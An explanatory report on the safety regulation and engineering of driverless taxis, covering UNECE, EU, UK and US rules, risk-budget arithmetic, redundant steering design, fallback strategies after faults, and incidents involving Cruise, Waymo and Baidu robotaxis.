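On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UNECE body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted two instruments on automated driving systems, Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation 185 (R185). According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft's central principle was that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The draft thus combined two of the yardsticks, and a manufacturer cannot satisfy them just by outperforming the average human driver.

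The standard contains no equivalent of the taxi's 10^-7. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft GTR does not prescribe a single performance metric. At a March meeting, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). R185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The factory robot falls under other laws.

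Both instruments distinguish functions that need a fallback user, who must be available to take over, from those that don't. The distinction roughly follows the line between Levels 3 and 4, and the taxi needs no such user. When a function does need one, the system has to assess whether that person is available before it hands over control. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have already asked for clearer wording. Their proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the October 2026 working papers, is that the system abandon a handover and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition if the person is still not suitably engaged when the time runs out.

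Governments are also still discussing how the rules should treat artificial intelligence. In October, Japan submitted a paper on systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. The paper describes concerns that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident, and proposes discussing whether these systems need their own requirements. A taxi that kept learning in service would add another problem, because evidence about the approved software might not apply to behaviour it learned later.

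The two instruments differ in legal force. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a successful vote establishes a global technical regulation, after which each party should begin adopting some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. GTR 26 is therefore in place but puts no direct duty on manufacturers. At a January meeting summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's delegate had described national rules based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

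As of October 2026, no manufacturer can yet obtain an approval under R185. The regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If no more than one-fifth of them do, R185 will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new framework would probably enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure for R185 takes longer.

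### European, British and American law

In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 already sets binding rules for fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and for cars that park themselves. It would cover the illustrative taxi as a predefined-area vehicle. The manufacturer would therefore need type approval, meaning that an authority examines the design and supporting evidence before the vehicle goes on sale.

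The regulation also contains the best legal precedent for the taxi's target. In a footnote, the European Commission gives an indicative figure of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. The taxi's limit is stricter than the Commission's figure because it also covers serious injuries.

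For some situations the regulation translates careful driving into arithmetic. If another vehicle cuts in ahead, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

The time to collision is the distance between the vehicles divided by v, their closing speed. β is the assumed braking of 6 m/s², ρ is the 0.1 seconds the system needs to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it needs to reach full braking. The first term includes a 2 because the closing speed averages half its initial value while the vehicle brakes. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. If the time to collision is shorter, the regulation no longer requires the vehicle to avoid the crash. Few people could begin braking within 0.1 seconds, so in this respect the rule requires more than a careful driver could do.

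The same formula affects who bears the risk. If a vehicle cuts in front of a shuttle with standing passengers, the regulation assumes the shuttle brakes at only 2.4 m/s², presumably because harder braking could throw them to the floor. The assumed braking goes back up to 6 m/s² when a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for road safety in Great Britain to be better with these vehicles than without them. An automated taxi that drove carefully but drew many passengers off trains could meet the first aim while making the second harder to achieve. The Act sets no numerical target. It distinguishes vehicles that need a "user-in-charge", who may have to take over, from vehicles that don't. The government has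 planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, new cars don't need government approval before they are sold. NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply. The standards cover equipment and crash protection, but none of them measures how well an automated system drives. A robotaxi developer therefore chooses its own risk target before launch, though NHTSA can still require a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk.

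Tesla is now testing the limits of self-certification. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Tesla had told the agency that the cars comply with every applicable standard, and the inquiry is examining how far Tesla's certification depends on treating certain standards as inapplicable, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

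Manufacturers can also ask for an exemption, which allows up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year. Zoox, another robotaxi developer, petitioned NHTSA and won approval in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said that the limit would not apply to the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Reuters that he could see no reasonable reading of the standards under which the car complies (Outlook Business, *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*).

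NHTSA is rewriting several rules that may seem pointless in a car that nobody drives, such as the one about mirrors. The existing standards stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). NHTSA's decision on the Cybercab will concern its legal compliance and will be little evidence of how safely it drives.

### How strict is 10^-7 per hour?

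NHTSA estimated that about 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven on US roads in 2024. To convert this into a rate per hour, we multiply by an assumed average speed. At 30 miles per hour,

1.2 × 10^-8 deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.6 × 10^-7 deaths per hour.

At 20 miles per hour the result is 2.4 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, and at 60 it is 7.2 × 10^-7. The assumed speed therefore affects the result more than yearly changes in the death rate do. At 30 miles per hour, a taxi that caused 10^-7 deaths per hour would be 3.6 times safer than US traffic as a whole.

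If human drivers cause four serious injuries for every death, their rate of serious harm is five times the fatality rate of 3.6 × 10^-7 per hour, or 1.8 × 10^-6 per hour. The illustrative taxi's limit would then be 18 times lower. Both comparisons are rough. The US average includes motorcycles, motorways and rural roads, none of which resemble the taxi's service. It also counts all deaths, while the taxi's target counts only the harm that the taxi causes.

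Even so, a risk of 10^-7 per hour adds up across many vehicles. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or 110 billion hours at 30 miles per hour. If every vehicle exactly met the taxi's target, there would be about 11,000 serious events a year.

Civil aviation seems far stricter, with a well-known limit of 10^-9 per flight hour, but that figure applies to each catastrophic type of failure separately. European guidance for large aeroplanes explains where it comes from. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or 10^-7 per hour. Regulators assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share:

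10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

Aviation's total for system failures is thus the same as the taxi's total for everything, although the consequences differ because one aircraft accident can kill hundreds of people. The taxi's designers can usefully copy the way aviation divides its total into smaller limits, because brake engineers cannot work out what they have to achieve from a limit for the whole vehicle.

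### Dividing the taxi's budget

The taxi's designers can treat 10^-7 per hour as a budget and give each source of harm a share. Here hardware faults get 10^-8, a tenth of the total. The other 9 × 10^-8 goes mainly to performance limitations but also has to cover coding errors, poor maintenance and mistakes by remote staff.

Hardware gets the smaller share because engineers know better how to control its failures. They have failure rates for connectors and computers and can add backups, but they have far less data on how often the taxi will misread a situation nobody foresaw. The hardware allowance is still strict. If the driving system has a hardware failure every 1,000 hours, only one in 100,000 of those failures can be allowed to cause serious harm.

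The developer divides the larger share among driving situations, so each gets only a small part of it. If turns across oncoming traffic get 10^-8 per hour and the taxi makes five such turns an hour, it may cause serious harm in no more than one turn in 500 million. The developer can move some of the allowance from one situation to another, for instance by planning routes with fewer difficult turns, as long as the total stays within 10^-7 per hour.

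Attacks do not fit into this arithmetic because they follow no steady rate and a single one can affect the whole fleet, but any harm they cause still counts against the target. If one attack per century caused 50 serious crashes in the fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, the average over 365 million hours of driving would be about 1.4 × 10^-7 serious crashes per hour, more than the entire budget. With one such attack every 1,000 years, the average would be 1.4 × 10^-8. Designers cannot determine from accident records which assumption is right, and the publication of a single software flaw could suddenly make both obsolete.

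Reserving a share of the budget for attacks would therefore give a false impression of precision. The designers can instead specify which attacks the taxi must withstand and how much harm a successful attack could do before somebody contains it. European law also treats attacks separately. Regulation 2022/1426 requires protection against unauthorised access under UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cyber security, but sets no permitted rate of successful attacks.

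### Narrower limits and what happens at the edge

If the taxi cannot meet its budget everywhere, the developer can restrict where and when it drives. Suppose the taxi causes serious harm at 5 × 10^-8 per hour in most conditions but at 10^-6 in rain at night, which accounts for a tenth of its hours. Its average is

0.9 × 5 × 10^-8 + 0.1 × 10^-6 = 1.45 × 10^-7 per hour,

which exceeds the target. Without night-time rain, the same taxi causes harm at 5 × 10^-8 per hour, half of what the target allows. The developer has not improved the software at all.

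Operating restrictions help less when the risk target is relative to human driving. The EU definition compares the taxi with manual driving within the same operating limits, and people drive more safely in dry daylight, so excluding difficult conditions raises the human benchmark too. Restrictions also don't necessarily make the city safer, since a passenger who can't get an automated taxi in the rain may call a car with a human driver.

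Lower speed brings a more dependable gain, because both kinetic energy and braking distance increase with the square of the speed. At 30 km/h a car has 36% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. European rules on self-parking cars make use of this. The EU's small-series scheme for driverless vehicles allows up to 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins lifting that cap with self-parking cars, which may drive no faster than 30 km/h. These cars must avoid every collision with a person, vehicle or obstacle in their path, with none of the exceptions that apply to faster vehicles. The law can set this stricter requirement because the narrow limits make the driving easier.

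All of this depends on the taxi detecting when it is about to leave its operating limits. Regulation 2022/1426 requires the system to recognise conditions such as rain, fog, darkness and missing lane markings, and to anticipate when it will leave those limits. When it reaches them, it must slow to a stop in the safest possible place and warn the remote operator, if it has one. It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², a rate that stops a car travelling at 50 km/h in about 24 metres. It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

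The time spent getting off the road also uses up some of the risk budget. If a taxi encounters night-time rain 100 times a year and needs ten minutes each time to reach a safe place, it spends almost 17 hours a year in conditions its developer excluded. At a rate of 10^-6 per hour, this adds about 5 × 10^-9 to its average rate of harm, a twentieth of the budget. Finishing every trip in the rain would add much more. Stopping as soon as the rain starts would also cause problems, because one shower could leave hundreds of taxis standing in traffic. It is better for the fleet operator to stop accepting trips before forecast rain arrives.

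Sensor errors make it harder to tell whether a vehicle has left its operating limits. The 2026 rules allow a self-parking car to continue if it appeared to leave its permitted area, for example because of a brief positioning error, but then confirms that it is still inside. A British paper on the UN rules, written for the October meeting, lists open questions about what counts as a mitigated risk condition and whether a driving function should switch off after leaving its operating limits. The factory robot's owner has an easier task, because a painted line, a door that closes and a speed setting can keep the robot within its limits.

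## Reliability: keeping control after a fault

Hardware faults may cause at most 10^-8 serious events per hour, a tenth of the taxi's risk budget. Better parts alone won't achieve that, so the taxi must also detect a failure, keep control of its movement and reach a place where it can safely stand still.

### Switching off with and without a driver

When a lane-keeping assistant detects a fault in its camera, it shuts down and lights a warning, and the driver steers without it. This fail-safe design works because a person can take over at once. In *Challenges in architecting fully automated driving*, Mohan, Törngren and colleagues (2016) point out that existing functions such as cruise control and emergency braking also shut down after a fault. A driverless system that uses them must therefore detect when they have failed and control the brakes and throttle directly. They conclude that the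 driving system will probably have to be fail-operational, both for its own faults and for faults in the vehicle it controls.

The factory robot is an easier case. If its computer fails, a relay cuts power to the motors, spring-loaded brakes close, and the robot stands in the aisle until a worker arrives. (A robot that balances on two legs would fall over.)

### A steering computer fails at 100 km/h

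Suppose the taxi's area includes an urban motorway. The taxi is travelling at 100 km/h through a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres when the computer that controls its steering motor fails.

In a fail-safe design, a watchdog circuit detects that the computer has stopped responding and disconnects the steering motor. This is sensible in an ordinary car, because a motor that steers the wrong way is worse than no motor. The steering wheel becomes heavier, but a shaft still connects it to the front wheels, so the driver can steer by hand.

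In the driverless taxi, nobody is holding the wheel. The tyres pull the front wheels towards straight ahead while the road curves away. If the lane is 3.7 metres wide and the taxi 1.9 metres, there are 0.9 metres to spare on each side. A car that leaves a bend of radius R in a straight line has moved about d²/(2R) sideways after d metres, so the taxi reaches the lane marking after

d = √(2 × 1,000 × 0.9) ≈ 42 metres,

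or 1.5 seconds. Even if it braked at 6 m/s² from the first instant, it would still be travelling at almost 60 km/h when it crossed the line.

A fail-operational design has two steering channels, each with its own computer, motor winding, position sensor and power supply. Channel B normally receives a message from channel A every 10 milliseconds. After five missing messages, B disconnects A and takes over. By then the taxi has travelled 1.4 metres and barely left its path. Channel B may supply only half the usual steering force. That is enough on a motorway but perhaps not for tight manoeuvres at low speed, so the driving system avoids them and steers for the shoulder. Changing lanes takes 22 seconds and braking gently at 2 m/s² takes another 14, so the taxi stops after 36 seconds and about 800 metres.

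A computer that stops running is the simplest fault to handle. If channel A instead keeps running but calculates the wrong angle, comparing the two channels shows that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. Designers can add a third channel and use the majority result, or they can build each channel from two processors that run the same calculation, so that the channel is disconnected when their results differ.

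### Failure rates and the ISO 26262 target

The formula R(t) = e^(−λt) rests on the assumption that a working part is equally likely to fail in any minute of its service life. If the chance of failure in a short time dt is λdt, the probability of survival falls by

dR = −λR dt,

and the solution is the exponential. When λt is small, the chance of failure is close to λt itself. A steering channel that fails at 10^-5 per hour has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a ten-hour shift and a one in 10 million chance during a 36-second stop.

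This assumption suits electronics between their early defects and the onset of wear. In *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems*, Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019) warn that engineers can no longer take this classical pattern for granted and have to monitor reliability throughout a system's life. They add that the effects of faults in newer processors, such as those built for neural networks, are only partly understood. A part with a low failure rate can also wear out long before its average time between failures. At 10^-8 failures per hour, that average is more than 11,000 years, but the part may wear out after 15.

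ISO 26262 uses such rates in its hardware targets. For a function graded ASIL D, random hardware failures must cause fewer than 10^-8 violations per hour of a safety goal, such as "the car must not lose its steering while moving". For ASIL B and C, the limit is 10^-7 per hour. Chip engineers count in FIT (failures per billion hours), so the ASIL D target is 10 FIT. At ASIL D, the standard also calls for no more than 1% of the relevant hardware's failure rate to come from faults that violate the goal on their own.

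The ISO target of 10^-8 per hour applies to each safety goal separately, while the taxi's hardware share, also 10^-8, covers all hardware together. If steering, braking, acceleration and power each just met the target, the total would be 4 × 10^-8 violations per hour. But many violations do no harm. If only one in ten seriously injured somebody, the four goals would contribute 4 × 10^-9 per hour, which is within the share. The calculation that follows is stricter and assumes that every complete loss of steering causes serious harm.

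### Two channels and one shared cause

A single channel that fails at 10^-5 per hour exceeds the taxi's hardware share by a factor of 1,000. With two channels, one or the other fails at 2 × 10^-5 per hour, and the taxi then needs 36 seconds, or 0.01 hours, to stop. If the failures are independent, the rate at which the taxi loses both before it has stopped is

2 × 10^-5 × (10^-5 × 0.01) = 2 × 10^-12 per hour.

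That is 5,000 times below the share. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables the other channel too. The taxi loses both at

0.01 × 10^-5 = 10^-7 per hour,

which is ten times the hardware share and 50,000 times the result for independent failures. The common-cause failures alone would use up the taxi's budget for serious harm of every kind.

| Steering design | Complete loss per hour | Compared with 10^-8 |
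|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10^-5 | 1,000 times too high |
| Two independent channels, stop within 36 seconds | 2 × 10^-12 | 5,000 times lower |
| Two independent channels, first failure hidden for up to 100 hours | 10^-8 | At the limit |
| Two channels, 1% shared causes | 10^-7 | 10 times too high |
| Three channels, the same 1% disables all three | 10^-7 | 10 times too high |
| Two channels, 0.1% shared causes | 10^-8 | At the limit |

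A third identical channel does not protect against a cause that disables all three. Designers improve reliability more by reducing shared causes from 1% to 0.1% or by making each channel ten times more reliable.

The 1% is an assumption, at the low end of the 1% to 10% range that industrial safety engineers often use. The developer can't measure the true value before launch, because at 10^-7 per hour even the fleet of 1,000 taxis would have such a loss only about once in three years. ISO 26262 deals with shared causes mainly through a separate analysis, in which engineers search the design for anything that could affect both channels. The quality of that search affects the result more than a more precise failure rate would.

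Backups need regular checks because they can fail unnoticed, as in the row on hidden failures. If channel B failed last month and nobody noticed, the taxi has been driving on one channel ever since. With checks every T hours, the taxi loses both channels at a rate of about λ²T per hour. If λ is 10^-5 per hour, that rate just meets the share with checks every 100 hours and exceeds it tenfold with checks every 1,000 hours.

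Duplication also makes breakdowns more frequent. If each of the 1,000 taxis had one steering channel, the fleet would have a steering failure about every ten days. With two channels each, a channel fails somewhere in the fleet about every five days and ends a trip, though almost always safely.

### Channels that don't fail together

Power is the first thing to back up, because every other backup depends on it. Two steering computers fed by one battery both stop when that battery fails. The taxi needs two supplies with separate fuses and cable routes, and a switch that isolates a short circuit before it pulls down the voltage on the healthy side. It should test the second supply under load before each shift. The supplies also have to last while the taxi waits. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, reported that some Waymo cars' batteries ran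 out in a traffic jam. A car with a flat battery can't move aside even after the road clears.

Ordinary cars have two brake circuits, but if powered braking fails, the driver's foot must supply the pressure. A driverless car needs a second powered source of pressure, and the parking brake can serve as a third, weaker way to stop. Braking the wheels on one side is a useful backup for steering because it turns the car slightly without any steering hardware. This protects against faults common to both steering channels, provided that the brakes don't rely on the same power supply or computer as the steering.

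*Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (Vyas and Xu, 2024) distinguishes redundancy, which duplicates a component, from diversity, which performs the same task in a different way. A second identical camera protects against the first one breaking, but not against low sun, which affects both. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, have different weaknesses, but heavy rain can degrade both cameras and lidar, and mud thrown up by a lorry can cover everything mounted on the front bumper. Designers therefore have to vary the position of sensors as well as their type.

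Two computers that run the same program share all its errors. If an unusual message crashes one, the same message will probably crash the other a moment later. A common remedy is a simpler second computer with separately written software that can only keep the taxi in its lane, slow it down and stop. Writing the software separately has limited benefit because programmers often find the same inputs difficult. Vyas and Xu caution that redundancy adds complexity, cost and new points of failure. For example, the switch that chooses between the two computers can fail and disable both.

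Mohan and colleagues considered how much of an existing truck a developer could keep. They compared five designs, from a robot in the driver's seat that presses the pedals to a vehicle designed from scratch. The robot would require no changes to the truck, but it would need sensors to detect the sounds, vibrations and smoke that a driver would notice, and the truck would keep every function that switches itself off after a fault. They concluded that deeper integration would eventually be unavoidable. The comparison is a reasoned analysis by academics and engineers at the truck maker Scania and includes no test results, but the problem they identified also affects robotaxis converted from ordinary cars.

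### Choosing where to stop

After a fault, the taxi usually has more than one fallback. Designers typically rank them, and the taxi uses the highest-ranked one that its remaining equipment allows.

| Fallback | Example of a fault | What must still work | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at reduced speed | One of several radars fails | Nearly everything | A slow car in fast traffic |
| Drive to the next safe stopping place | One steering channel fails | Steering, brakes, sensing and planning for several minutes | A second failure on the way |
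| Pull onto the shoulder | The main computer fails | Backup computer, steering, brakes and a view of the next lane | A lane change with reduced sensing |
| Stop in the lane | The sensors facing the next lane fail | Brakes and enough steering to follow the lane | A crash from behind; a blocked road |

After a fault, driving on to a safe place can be safer than stopping immediately. Suppose a stop in a motorway lane has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious crash. Suppose also that one steering channel has failed and the other has a 10^-5 chance of failing per hour. The chance that it fails during a ten-minute drive to a car park is 10^-5 × 1/6, or about one in 600,000, which makes driving on 60 times safer than stopping in the lane.

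The comparison changes if the first failure makes a second one more likely. If water made channel A fail, it may make channel B fail within minutes. Once B's failure rate has risen 60-fold, the shoulder becomes a better choice than the car park. The driving system therefore needs information on why a channel failed. Mohan and colleagues likewise say that a fail-operational system needs details of a failure as well as the fact that it happened.

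### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the lane of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs these events from an external investigation that Cruise commissioned.

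According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on its estimates of where the impact was, who else was involved and how severe it was. It classified this collision as a sideways impact and ordered the car to pull over. A left-side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already moving. The car stopped early only because her body made a front wheel spin, which triggered a degraded mode. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

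The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so this was a performance limitation that redundant computers would not have prevented. A movement meant to reduce risk injured someone because the car's model of its surroundings was wrong. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a person should not move again until a remote assistant has assessed the situation. The investigators accepted that an attentive human driver would have stopped to look.

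Cruise recalled 950 systems and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 3 × 10^-7 to 3 × 10^-6 per hour, or three to 30 times the illustrative taxi's entire budget. So one wrong fallback rule for a rare situation can add more risk than all the hardware faults combined.

Cruise's update would have kept the car stationary in this crash. But if a car had to stay put after every impact, one that a lorry had lightly scraped would remain in a motorway lane. The designers need a rule that lets the car move out of traffic if its sensors can confirm that nobody is underneath or close by. Otherwise, it should wait for a person to check.

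### When whole fleets stop

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the reply before proceeding.

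Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually continued by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car.

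*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) states that one stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire, and seven reported incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent much of the time on hold. The agency concedes that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. A developer who counts only collisions will miss this kind of harm.

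Each car was being cautious, but they all relied on the same remote team, and that caused the trouble. Such a team can suddenly become a bottleneck. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they handle 40 a minute. If each of 1,000 taxis asks for help once every 30 minutes of driving, about 33 requests arrive per minute, and the queue stays short. If each asks every 20 minutes, the full fleet would send 50 a minute, more than the team can handle. Stopped cars then accumulate until only 800 are still driving and sending requests, while the other 200 stand in the street, each for about five minutes.

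Waymo now receives an alert when such requests suddenly increase, and it can mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue, but it improves safety only if the assistants had rarely corrected the cars, because a car that sends no request must make the right decision by itself.

Experts interviewed by Reuters discuss larger disasters in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Koopman says regulators should require proof that operators can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations. An earthquake could cut the power, the mobile network and the link to the operations centre at the same time.

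Three months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, a fleet-wide stoppage in Wuhan, China, halted more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police reported a system malfunction and no injuries.

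凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. The loss reportedly triggered a minimal-risk strategy that stopped each car where it was. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. Its explanation of the stoppage is plausible but officially unconfirmed. Baidu had not commented on the cause when Bloomberg reported in April that China had suspended new permits for driverless vehicles (The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*).

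If the explanation is right, the cars used the lowest rung of the ladder although their steering, brakes and sensors still worked. A car in that condition can drive to the shoulder or a side street without outside help. According to the commentary, a draft mandatory Chinese standard completed in June requires an automated driving system to rely on its on-board equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

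*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that China was authorising robotaxis again. Baidu's cars returned to three districts of Wuhan by early August, after about four months, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网, 2026).

Both stoppages were city-scale common-cause failures. If 1,000 taxis each stopped independently once per 1,000 hours, the fleet would have about one stop an hour, and recovery crews could deal with them one by one. If a shared link fails, every car can stop within a minute, and the crews can reach only a few. Designers therefore also have to look for shared causes outside the vehicle, including the mobile network, the map server and the staff who answer requests.

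### How readily should a machine stop?

All these fallbacks start with detecting that something is wrong. A more sensitive detector misses fewer real faults but causes more needless stops. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, found such stops in a self-driving golf cart that they tested on rollers. The cart sometimes registered an object at a fixed, safe distance as too close and sent a brake command. A single command brought it to a complete stop before it could accelerate again. The researchers proposed that the cart react only to several brake commands in a row.

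Suppose a detector checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm in one image out of 10,000. If one alarm is enough to trigger braking, the vehicle brakes needlessly 3.6 times an hour. If it brakes only after three alarms in a row and the errors are independent, that falls to 3.6 × 10^-8 times an hour. Waiting for the third alarm delays braking by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a reflection that causes a false alarm in one image will usually still be there in the next.

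Needless stops are a safety problem for the taxi as well as a nuisance. Suppose dangerous faults occur at 10^-5 per hour and every missed one causes serious harm. One in 10,000 needless stops causes serious harm if the taxi stops in its lane, and one in a million if it reaches the shoulder. Stops after real faults are too rare to affect the result.

| Detector | Needless stops per hour | Faults missed | Serious harm per hour, stopping in lane | Serious harm per hour, stopping on the shoulder |
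|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10^-3 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.05 × 10^-7 | 6 × 10^-9 |
| Tolerant | 10^-5 | 1 in 100 | 1.01 × 10^-7 | 1.0 × 10^-7 |

If the taxi can only stop in its lane, the two detector settings are almost equally dangerous, and both exceed the hardware share about tenfold. Making the detector more sensitive reduces the harm from missed faults but increases the harm from stops in the lane. If the taxi can stop somewhere safer, the sensitive setting meets the hardware share. The tolerant setting hardly improves, since nearly all its harm comes from missed faults.

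The sensitive setting would still strand passengers ten times a day across the fleet of 1,000 taxis, compared with once every ten days for the tolerant setting. A graded response prevents some of these strandings. At the first weak sign of trouble, the taxi can slow down, increase its distance from other vehicles and run a self-test, and it needs to leave the road only if the test confirms the fault. The factory robot can use a more sensitive detector because stopping it endangers almost nobody. But if the robot halts the production line several times a shift, its owner has a strong reason to make the detector less sensitive, and the added risk may go unnoticed until a real fault occurs.

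## Safety: dangerous behaviour when nothing is broken

A second steering channel protects the taxi because two motors rarely break independently within the same half-minute, but running the same pedestrian detector on a second computer does not protect against the detector's mistakes. Suppose a man in a dark coat crosses the street at dusk behind a trolley stacked with boxes, and the detector classifies him as street furniture. The camera is clean, the processor calculates correctly and every self-test passes. The backup computer receives the same image and runs the same software, so it makes the same mistake, and comparing the outputs of two or even three such computers would reveal no error.

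The mistake comes from how the detector was trained. In machine learning, developers show a program many labelled images and adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. If few of the images contained people behind trolleys, the program may have learned nothing reliable about them, and an engineer would not find the gap by reading the code, because nobody wrote rules describing a pedestrian. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers cannot currently understand such components well enough to rule out dangerous behaviour in advance. A detector trained by another team on other images would sometimes give a different answer, which helps, but a scene that is rare in one collection of street images tends to be rare in others too.

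In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a marked crossing. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites the crash as a notable example of what poor safety requirements can lead to.

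### Known and unknown dangers

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it does not apply when a working detector overlooks a pedestrian. The car industry wrote another standard for such cases, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). The preliminary 2019 edition covered driver assistance and stated that higher levels of automation might need additional measures (Adler and Klaes, 2022, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*). The full 2022 standard extends to Level 5.

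ISO 21448 attributes dangerous behaviour to a weakness in the system combined with a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes the weakness. The weakness may be in the specification or in performance. Uber's designers, for example, did not provide for pedestrians away from crossings, which was a specification weakness. A camera that cannot distinguish a dark coat from a dark background has a performance weakness. Triggering conditions can include low sun, a wet road that reflects headlights and a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus.

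Robots can also behave dangerously when nothing is broken, although the standard applies only to road vehicles. Adler and Klaes describe a system that finds workers with an infrared camera, which relies on body heat reaching the camera through their clothing. A thick insulated jacket could block that heat. The site owner could restrict what people wear near the robot, which a taxi company cannot do for pedestrians.

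The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them.

| Area | Example for the taxi | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, not hazardous | An adult on a marked crossing at noon | Tests it again after every update |
| 2. Known, hazardous | A pedestrian in front of low sun | Improves the system or restricts its use |
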